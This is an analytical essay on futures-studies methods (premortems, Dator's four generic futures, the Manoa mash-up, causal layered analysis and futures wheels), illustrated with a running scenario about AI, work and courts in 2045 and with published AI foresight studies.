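No government or leading AI company appears to have published a full premortem of an AI policy or safety plan. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends premortems for organisations that use AI and compares them to the wargames that defence and intelligence agencies run, but it reports no results. People in online forums have sometimes asked one another to suppose that AI has killed everyone and to say what they should have done differently. These discussions lack the private writing and revised plan that Klein's procedure requires.

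In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models take a related step, listing the harms a reply might cause and analysing the consequences before answering. On a test of harmful requests in finance, law and medicine, scored from 1 (least harmful) to 5, one model averaged 3.38 without special instructions, 2.64 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.17 with the InvThink method. This resembles an ordinary risk review more than a premortem, because the model considers harms that could happen, whereas a premortem assumes the failure has already happened. The study measured the safety of the models' replies and did not test whether people imagine more varied futures.

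The AI safety community has something close to a postmortem. *Have we already lost* (2026) reviews the plan its author believed the community was following in 2024 and concludes that many of the plan's governance and policy proposals have failed, though the author does not think the cause is lost. If people in the community had written down in 2024 why they expected those proposals to fail, they could now count how many of their reasons were correct, which the 1989 study never did.

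## Dator's four generic futures

Backcasting and the premortem each examine one future that a group wants or fears. Jim Dator's method requires at least four futures, covering four preset kinds: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Most groups would write a continued growth scenario without help, so the method is useful mainly for the other three.

### How Dator arrived at four

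In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he first looked for the one true future that good data would let him predict. He found confident accounts that contradicted one another, though each made sense if he accepted its premises. He then collected images of the future from company plans, politicians' speeches, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and eventually decided that they fell into four groups.

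*Continued growth* assumes that the economy can keep growing and that governments and schools exist to help it do so. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments. A growth scenario can still include serious problems. *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials* (Bengston, Dator and colleagues, 2016) describes a growth scenario for 2050 in which rising seas have massively damaged the coasts, and entrepreneurs have responded by building settlements that float or sit underwater.

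In *Collapse* futures, something the present depends on, such as the climate, the economy or public morals, breaks down. The result may be a simpler society or human extinction.

In a *Discipline* future, people organise their lives around a creed, either because growth cannot last or because it destroys things they should value more. Dator's examples include Christian charity, love of the land and Juche, North Korea's state ideology.

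In a *Transformation* future, technology ends the present forms of life, perhaps including the human form. Dator lists robotics and AI among the causes. In an earlier version, which IFTF quotes, the change can also be spiritual.

Dator insists that none of the four futures is inherently good or bad. Some people would welcome collapse as an end to the economic rat race, and lawyers, doctors and soldiers already earn a living from other people's disasters. The rule is useful in a workshop, because people who regard collapse only as a warning have little reason to work out how anyone would live in it. But Dator also counts extinction as collapse, and the rule fails there because nobody survives. Extinction is one of the outcomes people debate with advanced AI, so in those scenarios the rule makes sense for collapse only if there are survivors.

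Dator also holds that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. This is itself a forecast of 25% each, although he says the future cannot be predicted. The figure also depends on how he grouped the futures. If he had counted high-tech and spiritual transformations separately, the same reasoning would give each of five types a 20% chance, and transformation as a whole would rise to 40%. A group can spend equal time on each future without accepting that they are equally probable.

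### The Manoa workshop

The method is named after the University of Hawaii's Manoa campus, where Dator taught. The four futures are one stage of a longer process, and he warns organisers not to skip any of it. Participants first discuss the history of their community or organisation, going back to its beginning if they can. They then air their complaints about the present, because people who haven't done so often dismiss talk of the future as a way of avoiding urgent problems. Next they discuss what is likely to be new over the next 20 to 50 years and what will carry on. They enter the four futures only after these discussions. Afterwards they describe a future they would prefer, decide what to do first to reach it, and set up a permanent unit to watch for changes and repeat the exercise. The whole process can take half a day or several months.

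For the four futures exercise, organisers need at least 12 people and divide them into groups of no more than ten. Each group reads about only one future and hears about the others when everyone reports back. Participants are instructed to treat their group's future as the world they were born into: "Love it, because you can't leave it." They work out what most people do all day, which of today's problems have gone and what new ones have appeared. They judge how probable and desirable this world is. Finally, they name five things to do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent its bad ones.

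Some organisers stage the futures as well as describing them. In August 2006, more than 500 residents attended the opening day of a project about Hawaii in 2050. Each walked, without any preparation, into one of four rooms that the organisers had filled with sounds, objects and "representatives" from one version of 2050. After 45 minutes they moved to a second room.

This procedure addresses familiarity bias more directly than backcasting, because participants do not choose the future and cannot argue about its likelihood until they have worked out how to live in it. But the organisers write the descriptions, so any present-day institution they assume without noticing will be in everybody's future. Dator also suggests pointing out at the end that most groups found a way to cope, which he takes as a sign that there is no worst case. This is weak evidence, because the groups had been told to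 respond positively.

### Deductive forecasting, and a court in 2045

Dator also uses the four futures without a workshop. In *deductive forecasting*, a futurist takes any present role, institution or value (Dator's example is the family) and works out its general features in each of the four kinds of society. Although Dator calls this forecasting, it produces scenarios.

In a stricter version described by Bengston and colleagues, the futurist identifies the forces that shaped the institution in the past and gives each force a different value in each future. Every detail must come from one of those forces or from a newly emerging development, and must have published evidence behind it. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* describes a similar exercise, in which four teams considered the same eight forces and each drafted a scenario of 400 to 600 words.

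A writer can rewrite the 2045 example this way by following the court through it. The cost of bringing a case and people's reasons for obeying the judgment both shape courts.

**Growth.** AI lawyers make suing almost free. Suppose 10,000 judges once heard 10 million cases a year, which gave them about two hours for each. If the number of cases rises a hundredfold, they have 72 seconds for each. AI drafts the judgments and the judges sign them. People obey because the police and the banks still enforce what a judge has signed. The rest of the original picture stays the same because it was already a growth future.

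**Collapse.** A fault spreads through the AI that every office uses. The companies fail and stop paying taxes, so the citizens' income stops too. Hardly anyone under forty has done office work, and nobody can search the court records. Neighbours take a dispute to someone they both trust, who settles it in an afternoon. The loser accepts the decision because he will need help with next year's harvest, but a stranger has little hope of a fair hearing.

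**Discipline.** After a narrow escape from that disaster, voters decide that people must judge, teach and nurse one another, and ban AI from all three jobs. The citizens' income now comes with a duty to serve on a jury for one month a year. In a country of 50 million adults, about 4.2 million are serving at any time, enough for nearly 350,000 juries of twelve. Each case takes a great deal of people's time, but they obey the judgments because they helped make them.

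**Transformation.** AI systems own most property and make most agreements with one another. When two of them disagree, they merge into a third system, which keeps the property of both. Settling a dispute this way takes only computing time, and nobody has to obey a judgment because the two parties no longer exist. A few human groups still hold trials as historical re-enactments.

In the first three worlds, something still settles disputes between separate parties. The fourth has no such parties, and a group would be unlikely to think of it unless the method required a world in which present forms had ended. However, deductive forecasting always starts from something that exists today. A group can use it to work out what might happen to courts, but is less likely to come up with an institution with no present counterpart.

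### Where growth ends and transformation begins

Advanced AI makes it hard to distinguish growth from transformation. In Bengston and colleagues' growth scenario, new industries create jobs for people who lose work to machines. Without that assumption, growth could come from machines that replace people, which is close to what Dator means by transformation. The two already overlap in a set of futures he wrote for students of space exploration. One of its growth futures combines great wealth with a huge underclass of people who have little or no work. In its transformation future, artificial beings do almost all the work, and Dator adds "growth?" in brackets after mentioning their endless production.

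The speed of growth matters too. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.8 times as large after twenty years, while one that grows by 30% a year is 190 times as large. It is hard to believe that wages, firms and courts would stay the same in the second case, even though a statistician could call it continued growth.

A group can avoid some of this confusion by sorting futures by who makes the decisions instead of how much the economy produces. Two scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) differ in roughly this way, although the report does not base them on Dator's types. Both assume AI that matches most humans at most intellectual tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people remain involved in most tasks and many new roles appear. In "Transformation Economy", AI replaces people in most tasks, and the profits largely go abroad. The 2045 example falls between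 the two, because its office workers have lost their jobs but its human owners and voters have kept their power.

A ban or slowdown on advanced AI usually counts as discipline. That label fits a society that gives up the technology because it values human judgment. It fits less well if governments pause for ten years to make AI safe and then resume development, since the pause is then a step toward growth or transformation.

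Later practitioners have redefined the type so that it can include a pause. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* lists it as "new equilibrium" or "constraint", in which a system under challenge changes enough to become stable again. This definition is easier to apply to a company or a profession, but it no longer requires a society organised around a different value. A group can therefore satisfy it by describing the present with some problems fixed.

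### Is four the right number?

Dator sorted the images by his own judgment. He does not report how many there were, or whether someone else would have sorted them into the same four groups. He also sets aside images in which little changes and images in which the future is in God's hands.

Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, object that futurists widely use the four types even though nobody has rigorously tested whether they account for the variety of human imagination. For *The six scenario archetypes framework* (2020), they analyzed 140 science-fiction films set in the future and identified six archetypes. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a list. The definitions below come from Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, which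 reproduces them at length. The last column roughly matches each archetype to Dator's types.

| Archetype | What the world is like | Nearest of Dator's four |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Decay | Corporations rule, governments are weak, and living conditions or values are decaying | Growth |
| Threats and New Hopes | Life is much as now, but a catastrophe is coming and governments unite to stop it | Growth, under threat |
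| Wasteworlds | A catastrophe has happened, and survivors live in scattered tribes | Collapse |
| The Powers That Be | Humanity has recovered from a catastrophe under totalitarian rule | Discipline, by force |
| Disarray | Crime, war, infertility or disease plagues an otherwise familiar world | Partial collapse |
| Inversion | A superior species, agent or civilisation has outpaced or subjugated humanity | Transformation, against people's will |

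Most of the six look like subdivisions or mixtures of Dator's types, but inversion does not fit them well. Dator describes transformation as a future that people anticipate and welcome. If AI took power from people who did not want to give it up, few of them would welcome the change. "Collapse" would also be a poor description, because civilisation might go on growing in complexity.

The study sampled films, so its count of six kinds of future may not hold for other sources. Films need conflict, and none of the six shows people choosing restraint and living contentedly with it, although many religious communities do so now. Dator also drew on laws, plans and opinion polls, where such images may be more common.

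Another study, *Extracting scenario archetypes* (Fergnani and Jackson, 2019), assumes Dator's four futures rather than testing them. It used quantitative text analysis to extract information on each of the four from documents about the future of work, then presented the results as four narratives. The technique saves researchers time in collecting material, but it could not have discovered a fifth type because the researchers fixed the number at the start.

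In *Scenario Archetypes*, Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues studied published scenarios instead of films. They found more than 450 from 1997 to 2011 and sorted over 160 of them under a different scheme, with three types of world and six scenarios. They judged four of the six distinct enough to use. Dator also has four futures, but their contents are different. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues too sorted the material into categories that someone else had already created.

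Dator's four types may work better as descriptions of periods than of whole futures. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) assigned them to scenarios set a thousand years ahead, and sometimes gave one scenario two types. It labelled one "growth/collapse" because both had happened along the way, and another "discipline/collapse" because a single ruler was gathering power while most people's lives got worse. In *mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons*, practitioners similarly report that their clients tended to put continuation first, collapse or a new equilibrium next, and transformation last. If the types can follow one another, a group could ask in what order they might occur as advanced AI arrives, instead of choosing only one.

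### AI scenarios that use the four types

The accounting and consulting firm EY has published four futures of AI for 2030, labeled growth, transform, constraint and collapse. *Unlocking Possibilities* defines growth as steady improvement in AI agents, and transformation as the result of artificial general intelligence spreading. Constraint follows a series of failures, including errors in medical diagnosis and financial reports. Collapse means that one company or other body dominates AI. This would be bad for competitors, but Dator would probably class it as a kind of growth. In all four futures, executives still need a strategy, as EY's readers do. When EY first polled industry leaders, half thought growth was the most likely, which is the future Dator says people usually start with. The labels gave these leaders more futures to consider but did not move many of them away from growth.

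*The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) applies Dator's types to particular AI risks. An AI that runs a city for its residents' own good could lead to discipline. AI whose workings nobody can inspect could support growth while it performs well, but cause trust to collapse if it fails. AI agents that collude could bring about a transformation in which they share in government. Ackerman used these ideas in two graphic novellas made with the help of AI, each with two possible endings, but has not yet tested their effect on readers.

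Many other sets of four AI futures come from crossing two uncertainties, not from Dator's work. For example, a contributor to a collection by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, built four futures for 2040 by asking whether people will be able to choose how they deal with AI and whether AI will be able to refuse illegal orders. The method suits someone who already knows which two questions matter most. But everything else can stay as it is now, so all four futures may have the same money, courts and families.

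Adding more uncertainties does not necessarily solve this problem. For its first set of AI scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. This set is more varied than two uncertainties would produce, but the experts could choose only among combinations of the same five uncertainties. Each of Dator's types requires a different kind of society, although a lazy writer can still meet that requirement with a cliché.

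### Clichés and the Manoa mash-up

A group can fill in all four futures in ten minutes with stock images from films, such as flying cars, ruins, a dictator and a robot. *Beyond archetypes* (2021) objects that fixed types obscure the differences between the stories people sort into them. For example, Fergnani and Song put *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* under the same heading, although the three films imagine very different worlds. Five of their six film archetypes involve some catastrophe, so a workshop that uses them may just repeat disaster plots.

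The article recommends learning from literary novels instead. In one of its examples, David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest*, video calls catch on and then fail because people miss the luxury of not being seen. None of Dator's types would lead a writer to that idea, because it depends on how people feel about using a device, not on what kind of society they live in.

The Manoa school addresses part of this problem. Bengston and colleagues say that the types should guide a scenario without constraining it, and that trends alone are never enough. They say a futurist must also include emerging issues, which are small developments that could grow and disrupt the trends, and they regard finding these as the futurist's main contribution. This should help against stock images, because a real oddity from today's news has no standard place in a film plot, but only if the group lets the oddity change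 the story rather than adding it as a background detail.

The *Manoa mash-up* starts from such oddities and does without the four types altogether. Its name comes from a different Manoa method, which begins by scanning for signs of change, and Curry and Schultz treat that method and the four types as separate in their comparison of scenario techniques. Pereira, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *From fAIrplay to climate wars*, used the mash-up to write scenarios about removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight back into space. Nineteen participants met for five days in Maryland in May 2019. Small groups received "seeds", things that play a small part in the world today but could come to play a large one, such as a universal basic income. Each group did the following:

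1. It imagined each seed fully grown, in the distant future.
2. It traced the consequences of each seed, and the consequences of those.
3. It looked for places where the consequences of different seeds reinforced or contradicted one another.
4. It turned the result into a story.
5. It worked out how the world could get there from the present.

Pereira and colleagues added two things to the usual procedure. The facilitator physically threw surprise events at the groups at unpredictable moments. The groups also marked points where a different decision would have changed the story, so each story branched into several scenarios.

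In the 2045 example, one seed could be the automated systems that already settle complaints in online shops, and another the citizens' assemblies that some governments choose by lot. If both grow fully, the systems settle nearly all private disputes and the assemblies write the laws. This creates a conflict that none of the four generic futures supplied. The companies keep their rulings secret, so the assemblies cannot find out how their laws are applied. An assembly might respond by demanding that every ruling be public, and people might then stop bringing disputes that embarrass them.

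The climate groups' stories drew attention to four influences that existing climate scenarios usually leave out: people's motivation to cut emissions, the temptation to cut less because a technical fix exists, social unrest, and trust in institutions. The researchers also turned the scenarios into an online game, which more than 15,000 people played in its first two weeks. The researchers did not ask a similar group to write scenarios without the method, and three of the participants were professional fiction writers, who may have written unusual stories anyway.

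## Causal layered analysis

Dator's method gives a group several kinds of society to imagine, while causal layered analysis begins with the words people use to describe a present problem. In a revised version of *Causal Layered Analysis*, Inayatullah uses the example of asking how many managers a country will need in ten years. Anyone who asks this assumes that the country will have managers. A group could ask instead what skills managers will need, whether anyone will need managers, or why societies rely so heavily on command and control. If the group asks only about numbers and skills, all its scenarios will include managers.

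### How words limit the futures people consider

The method draws on poststructuralism, which Inayatullah associates mainly with Michel Foucault. It holds that the terms of a debate determine which futures people can imagine, and that some groups benefit from those terms. In *Causal Layered Analysis*, the 1998 paper that introduced the method, Inayatullah uses population as an example. A forecast of population growth leads people to ask how many births are too many, whereas a forecast of consumption might lead them to ask how much the rich use. States and religious institutions help make one question seem natural and the other odd. Inayatullah therefore wants to "undefine" the future before anyone describes it.

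The 1998 paper goes further and treats language as part of what makes reality, which many readers will reject. The method also works with the weaker claim that words direct attention. For example, a ministry that counts only births will write policies about births, even though the words used for people don't change how many live in the country.

### The four layers

Participants in a 1993 course in Thailand applied the method to Bangkok's traffic. For each layer, the table shows what belongs there, what the participants found, and who is usually expected to solve a problem framed that way, according to Inayatullah.

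| Layer | What belongs in it | Bangkok's traffic | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | Headlines, statistics and the official account, which people rarely question | The city has traffic jams and pollution, so hire transport planners | Governments or companies |
| Social causes | Economic, political and historical explanations | The city has too few roads, so build more | Partnerships between groups |
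| Worldview | Beliefs that make some explanations look relevant and others not | Thailand's model of growth draws wealth and people into the capital, so decentralise the economy | Citizens and voluntary associations |
| Myth or metaphor | Stories and images that people feel more than they argue for | Thais need new images of what it means to be Thai | Leaders and artists |

A planner who looks for social causes may dispute every figure in the litany and still take for granted that a growing city needs more roads. To question that, the planner has to ask why so many people must come to Bangkok to earn a living. "Myth" here means a story, true or false, that shapes how people see an issue, often without their noticing it.

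Inayatullah insists that no layer matters more than the others. Bangkok's commuters need to get to work next week, and a new image of Thailand will not get them there. The solutions at different layers should support one another. For example, a city that wants people to stay in the provinces should also put jobs there.

### Down the layers and up again

Inayatullah's later manual, also called *Causal Layered Analysis* (2017), describes several versions of the procedure. A version that rebuilds the future from a new metaphor goes roughly as follows.

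1. The group states the issue as a headline or a number.
2. It lists the causes and the policies that would follow from them.
3. It asks which worldview makes those causes seem the important ones, and how other people with a stake in the issue would see it.
4. It sums up each worldview in a short metaphor or saying. If someone starts explaining a metaphor at length, the facilitator politely stops them, because a metaphor that needs explaining will not persuade anyone.
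5. It chooses a new metaphor.
6. It works back up, asking what worldview, institutions and headlines would fit the new metaphor.

A state library did this in a workshop. Its staff had seen themselves as "keeper of the collection", and its budget depended on how many books it lent. They chose "innovator in the gardens" instead. The rebuilt library has workshops and 3-D printers as well as books, staff and visitors create things together, and the budget depends on how many people come in. The new budget rule matters most, because a library still funded per loan would have a reason to go back to lending books.

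Groups can also act out the layers. At a meeting of futurists in Italy in 2013, one table wrote headlines, another explained their causes, a third spoke for people with different worldviews, and a fourth looked for metaphors. The first headline was "Futurist wins Nobel Prize". Other tables objected to singling out one person, so the prize went to a community of futurists. Then someone playing a critical futurist objected that the Nobel Prize belonged to the present, and the headline became "Futurists win new Gaian alternative award", which still kept the idea of an award.

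Some of the manual's best results concern beliefs that people already held but had not admitted. Civil servants drafting a policy on working from home discovered during the role-play that they thought employees were lazy. Staff at a national bank planned a centre of excellence in knowledge, then realised they believed success depended on who you know. Like the reasons that come out in a premortem, these findings could save an organisation from a policy its own staff would undermine. They are less useful for imagining an unfamiliar society, because they reveal only what participants already believed.

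### The 2045 example, rebuilt from a metaphor

The 2045 example addresses a familiar worry, "AI will take the jobs," which the group starts with as its litany. The news reports how many office jobs are lost each month, and people wait for the government to act.

The group then turns to social causes. Employers replace office staff because AI costs less. Former office workers compete for jobs in nursing and construction, which pushes down pay there. Much of the money that once went to wages goes to the AI's owners. In the backcast, a 50% tax on AI profits was enough to pay each adult $20,000. The government could instead give citizens half the shares in the AI companies. If the companies paid out all their profit, each adult would receive the same amount as a dividend.

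Voters might not treat the two payments alike. Taxpayers often ask why someone on benefits isn't looking for a job, but seldom ask a shareholder the same question. The group traces this difference to a worldview in which people earn their worth by working or by owning something. That belief makes the loss of jobs frightening even when nobody loses any money. It also helps explain why the original picture includes an income for citizens but not what they do all day. To see the belief from outside, the group thinks of people who don't share it, such as a monk, or a grandmother who has never had a paid job and whom the whole street asks for advice.

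At the deepest layer, the group finds the metaphor of AI as a servant, who does the work, owns nothing and obeys. Someone who thinks of AI this way will ask whom it serves and whether it might turn on its master, and most proposals for taxing or controlling AI address one of those questions. Thinking of AI as a tool would have raised similar questions, but not whether it might turn on its owner.

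Suppose one participant now suggests "guest" as a metaphor for AI. In many traditions, a host may not sell or command a guest. Hosts gain honour from what they provide, and the guest is free to leave. The group rebuilds each layer to fit this metaphor.

| Layer | AI as servant | AI as guest |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | "AI takes another 40,000 jobs" | "Third town this year loses its guests" |
| Social causes | Companies own AI and sell its work; governments tax them and pay an income | Nobody may own an AI system. Towns offer electricity and computers, AI systems choose where to stay, and each town shares out the designs, medicines and advice they leave |
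| Worldview | People earn their worth by working or owning | People earn their standing by what they give |
| Metaphor | Servant | Guest |

The citizens' income disappears, because no company sells AI and there are no AI profits to tax. A town council cannot command its AI guests but badly wants to keep them, so an AI system without a vote can still influence an election by letting it be known that it may leave. The group also finds a new inequality between towns. If 5 million AI systems spread evenly over 1,000 towns, each town has 5,000. If the 100 most attractive towns host 80% of them, those towns have 40,000 each and the rest have about 1,100. People in the poorer towns might well prefer the old tax on AI profits, which paid for the citizens' income.

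This world no longer has AI companies, and its human voters share power with systems that cannot vote. It still has towns, councils, elections and today's human lifespans. Lifespans stayed the same because the group began with a headline about jobs, and nothing beneath it led to the subject of ageing. The manual recommends starting from a current problem, so the method can easily miss an assumption that nobody is complaining about.

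The new metaphor of a guest also added the assumption that AI systems have wishes and can act on them. Whether they will have wishes in 2045, and whether anyone will let them leave, are questions about technology and law that choosing a metaphor does not settle. A group that likes its new metaphor may forget that it has not answered them.

### What people have concluded about AI

Farrow (2019), in *To Augment Human Capacity*, applied the layers to the past 5,000 years of AI, a span that makes sense only if AI includes much older efforts to extend human abilities. Farrow traces AI's origins to a drive to expand mental and physical capacity, seek advantage and survive. The paper combines the layers with Foucault's way of writing history, which looks for breaks between one way of thinking and the next. Farrow concludes that war, displacement, ageing populations and worries about energy and ecology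 have shifted the worldviews behind AI, and with them the headlines, policy responses and research priorities. The abstract describes a historical analysis, mentions no participants and does not discuss advanced AI.

*The itching back of a cyborg* (Dufva and Slotte Dufva, 2020), published in the journal *Research in Art Education*, comes closer to the 2045 example. Dufva and Slotte Dufva analysed the slogan that AI is "the new electricity" themselves, without participants. Under the slogan they found a system in which AI brings growth and welfare, then a worldview they call "capitalism on steroids", and finally the myth of a universal cure. They adopt the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's word for such a technology, *pharmakon*, which in Greek means both remedy and poison. One of their sources, a report for the European Commission, discusses a universal basic income. In their reading, even this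 idea stays within the assumptions of economic growth and unstoppable technical progress. The same criticism applies to the citizens' income in the 2045 example.

Dufva and Slotte Dufva then rebuilt the layers from two other myths. In the first, the "eternal cyborg", people merge with machines to live longer or forever, and the headline becomes that AI is the way to the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI surpasses everything. In the second, AI is one being in an ecosystem, and people depend on it much as they depend on the bacteria in their gut. Most of the paper concerns present systems such as trading algorithms and social media feeds, but the cyborg version covers advanced AI.

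The two results show how much depends on the metaphor a group chooses. Dufva and Slotte Dufva acknowledge that the cyborg version keeps the original's faith in technical progress and its focus on human beings. The cyborg is also a stock figure of science fiction. The ecosystem version changes the worldview more, but its new headline, "AI as one piece of the puzzle", leaves out who runs the computers and how people get food. Dufva and Slotte Dufva offered both versions as illustrations of the process, and a group that wanted a usable scenario would have to add the institutions.

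Milojević and Inayatullah's *Love, Power, and Spirit* (2026) is a personal essay that also draws on workshops they led. They do not report how many people took part. Participants' metaphors for AI included a surveillance monster, a guardian angel and a bureaucratic assistant. One senior futurist felt that using AI was a kind of cheating, then came to think of it as grace. Workshop participants in Thailand imagined a holographic AI Buddha that would give each person moral guidance. A year later, Inayatullah and a coder built a digital Buddha that answers questions using Buddhist texts.

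The essay contains four scenarios and a table of the four layers. In its account of the present, AI is a monster or an assistant and wealth is concentrated at the centre. In the transformed future, AI is a "partner in evolution", communities jointly own AI platforms, and people respect spiritual and intuitive knowledge. Milojević and Inayatullah move from their experience of current language models to sentient AI, legal rights for robots and marriages between people and AI. They give no dates and do not work out what such systems could do.

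Their second scenario, "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", resembles the 2045 example. Traditional jobs disappear and some countries pay a basic income, but wealth still accumulates at the centre. They class this as marginal change. They openly prefer the future they describe most warmly, so the essay is better evidence of what two experienced futurists hope for than of how wide a range of futures the method leads people to consider.

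### Do deeper layers cause the ones above?

Although the method is called causal, Inayatullah leaves it unclear how the layers affect one another. Virmajoki (2020), in *Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, asks whether explanations in terms of social causes are evidence for claims about worldviews, or whether people need a worldview before they can give such explanations. Virmajoki is sympathetic to the method and thinks philosophers of science could help answer this question.

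The answer matters for the 2045 example, in which the group claimed that people fear losing their jobs because they believe worth comes from work. If social facts can count as evidence, a researcher could check whether people who hold that belief more weakly also worry less about automation. But if the belief determines what counts as work, surveys that leave out the grandmother's unpaid work already reflect that belief, so they are a poor test of the group's claim.

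Inayatullah replies that the layers overlap, and that arguing over what belongs where defeats their purpose, which is to produce new kinds of thinking. His own examples move between layers. In 1998 he discussed the idea that "bigger is better" under worldview in his Bangkok example, but by 2004 he listed it as a myth.

This reply is enough for a group that wants more varied scenarios, because putting a useful idea in the wrong row doesn't make it less useful. But the manual also claims that a desired future is unlikely to come about without a story to support it, and the reply doesn't establish that causal claim. The library, for example, might have prospered just as much with the new budget and the old motto. Testing the claim would require comparing organisations that changed their rules and their metaphor with organisations that changed only their rules.

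### What the layers leave out

In *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, Riedy objects that the method has almost no place for the individual mind. Riedy uses the writer Ken Wilber's Integral Theory, which distinguishes four views of any subject: how individuals behave, how systems work, what individuals think and feel, and what a culture shares. In Riedy's analysis, the litany and social causes cover behaviour and systems, while worldview and myth both cover shared culture, so personal psychology is largely missing. Riedy thinks this does little harm for most questions about a whole society, but it matters when one powerful person can decide the outcome. In the 2045 example, the head of the largest AI company might refuse to pay the tax because of an old quarrel with a minister, and examining cultural metaphors would not reveal that motive.

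The manual does include a version for individuals. One woman who was unsure about marriage moved from images of a bird in flight and a bird in a cage to one of a bird on a ledge. People can therefore use the layers on themselves, but this version doesn't give a group studying a tax system a layer for the minister's quarrel.

Riedy also thinks the method favours cultural explanations, because calling culture "deeper" makes it sound more important than prices or machines. Inayatullah denies giving any layer priority, but the worry is reasonable. For example, if AI becomes so cheap that anyone can run it at home, AI companies' profits may vanish whether people think of it as a servant or a guest.

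According to Riedy, some participants cannot step outside their own worldview even with help, because they have not reached the necessary stage of personal development. One of Inayatullah's cases suggests a simpler explanation. Senior managers at an Australian university used the layers to discuss a cut in government funding. Inayatullah calls this the least satisfying of all his analyses, because the group found it nearly impossible to think about money differently. Everyone's job depended on the existing way of thinking about it. The managers produced four scenarios, including a virtual university and the collapse of the whole system, but they still took money for granted. Inayatullah thought afterwards that they should have spent more time on emerging issues that might change how universities are funded.

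As a remedy, Riedy proposes looking at all four views and ranking worldviews by how developed and inclusive they are. This would help a group choose between scenarios, but only if the group accepts Wilber's ranking. It would also require facilitators to judge how developed the participants are, which is a lot of power to give a facilitator.

### Translation and the facilitator

The myth layer is hard to translate into some languages. Tang, who studies foresight in Taiwan, points out that one Chinese word for myth means "stories about gods" and another suggests confused thinking, neither of which is what Inayatullah means. Tang showed five Taiwanese friends, all with postgraduate education, a list of Inayatullah's myths, such as "doctor knows best". Four saw no connection with stories about gods, and the fifth saw one only by using a Western idea of myth. Five friends are too few to generalize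 from, but the dictionary meanings alone would be enough to confuse workshop participants.

Tang proposes two replacements. A *core belief* is a deep assumption about how society works, and a *heroic myth* is a story whose hero people imitate. To illustrate heroic myths, Tang describes a man who disarmed a knife attacker on a train in Taichung in 2024 and said that the hero of a Japanese cartoon had given him the courage. The distinction is useful in English too. The idea that people earn their worth by working is a core belief, and people act on it whenever they apply for a job. "AI is a servant" may be only a figure of speech. If so, replacing it will not change what anyone does. Tang makes the same complaint about many of the metaphors that workshops produce.

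Much also depends on the facilitator, who explains the layers, decides when a metaphor is good enough and notices when someone has confused a headline with a myth. The manual advises people to take part in an exercise before running one, and warns facilitators against playing the expert.

The manual's tables give some reason for concern, because different cases end in similar worldviews. The library moves from expertise to "co-creation", and a university from dominant lecturers to "creative partnerships". An overworked individual moves from a linear outlook to a "pluralistic-ecological" one, and in the 2026 essay the whole world adopts an "inclusive and ecological worldview". Participants may want similar things, or they may have picked up what their facilitator hoped to hear. Case studies written by the facilitator cannot separate the two explanations. Inayatullah concedes that the method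 belongs to a worldview of its own, and he tries to limit the danger by having participants speak for people who disagree. For example, in a role-play about working from home, someone playing a wife said she would rather her husband stayed at the office, an objection that nobody promoting the policy had considered.

Inayatullah's 1998 paper and his manual rely on case studies. Neither reports a controlled test, and nor do Riedy, Tang or Virmajoki. In a suitable test, two sets of groups could start from "AI will take the jobs" and spend the same time on it. One set would stop at social causes, while the other would go on to worldview and metaphor before rebuilding. People who didn't know which set had written each scenario would then count the present-day institutions left in it. Using several facilitators with different politics would show whether the ecological endings come from the layers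 or from the facilitator.

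## Futures wheels and indirect consequences

A futures wheel starts from a single change rather than a present problem. A group asks what would follow from that change, then what would follow from those results. The participants don't have to imagine a strange world at the start, because a series of ordinary steps may lead to one.

### How a group draws a wheel

In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) recalls inventing the method in 1971 as an education student. Futurists, company planners and government advisers later adopted it, and it needs only paper, a pen and some people.

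1. The group writes a trend or event in the middle of the page.
2. It asks what would follow directly and writes each answer at the end of a spoke. These answers form the first ring.
3. It then forgets about the middle, treats each answer in the first ring as a fact, and asks what would follow from that. The new answers form the second ring.
4. It does the same again for the third ring.
5. It reviews the whole wheel and removes whatever now looks unrealistic.

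The group finishes each ring before it starts the next. Bengston, in a research note for the US Forest Service also called *The Futures Wheel*, warns that following one chain straight outwards leads to poorer ideas, though he cites no test of this. He recommends groups of four to six people who don't all think alike, and usually stops at the third ring because anything beyond it is too tenuous.

Vague answers soon stall the process. *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a guide from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), gives the example "Overcrowding affects education", which suggests few further consequences. If the group writes that long journeys from informal settlements keep children out of school, it can more easily identify consequences for the next ring. The guide also calls for at least one good and one bad consequence at every level.

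Glenn found that the original wheel did not always produce a broad enough range of answers. Economists, for example, listed mostly economic consequences. In his second version, the group first chooses several areas, such as politics, culture and the environment, and looks for consequences in each. His third version adds the history of the change and what is happening alongside it now. Choosing areas in advance makes the consequences more varied, but the areas come from the present, so a group that reserves a spoke for education will probably list consequences for schools.

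Whatever a group puts in the middle of a wheel also stays fixed while the group works out its consequences. Glenn once drew a wheel for a "conscious" video recorder of the future. It would obey spoken commands, search remote libraries for programmes its owner might like, pay for them electronically and make recommendations based on viewing habits. Streaming services now do most of this without a video recorder, which hardly anyone still owns.

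### A day's legal work for five cents

The 2045 example is too broad for one wheel, so suppose the group writes in the middle only that a day's legal work costs five cents. Its first ring has five consequences:

- People can afford a contract for any job, however small.
- Anyone can challenge any government decision.
- Tenants have every clause of a lease checked before they sign.
- Law schools lose most of their students.
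- People sue over trivial losses.

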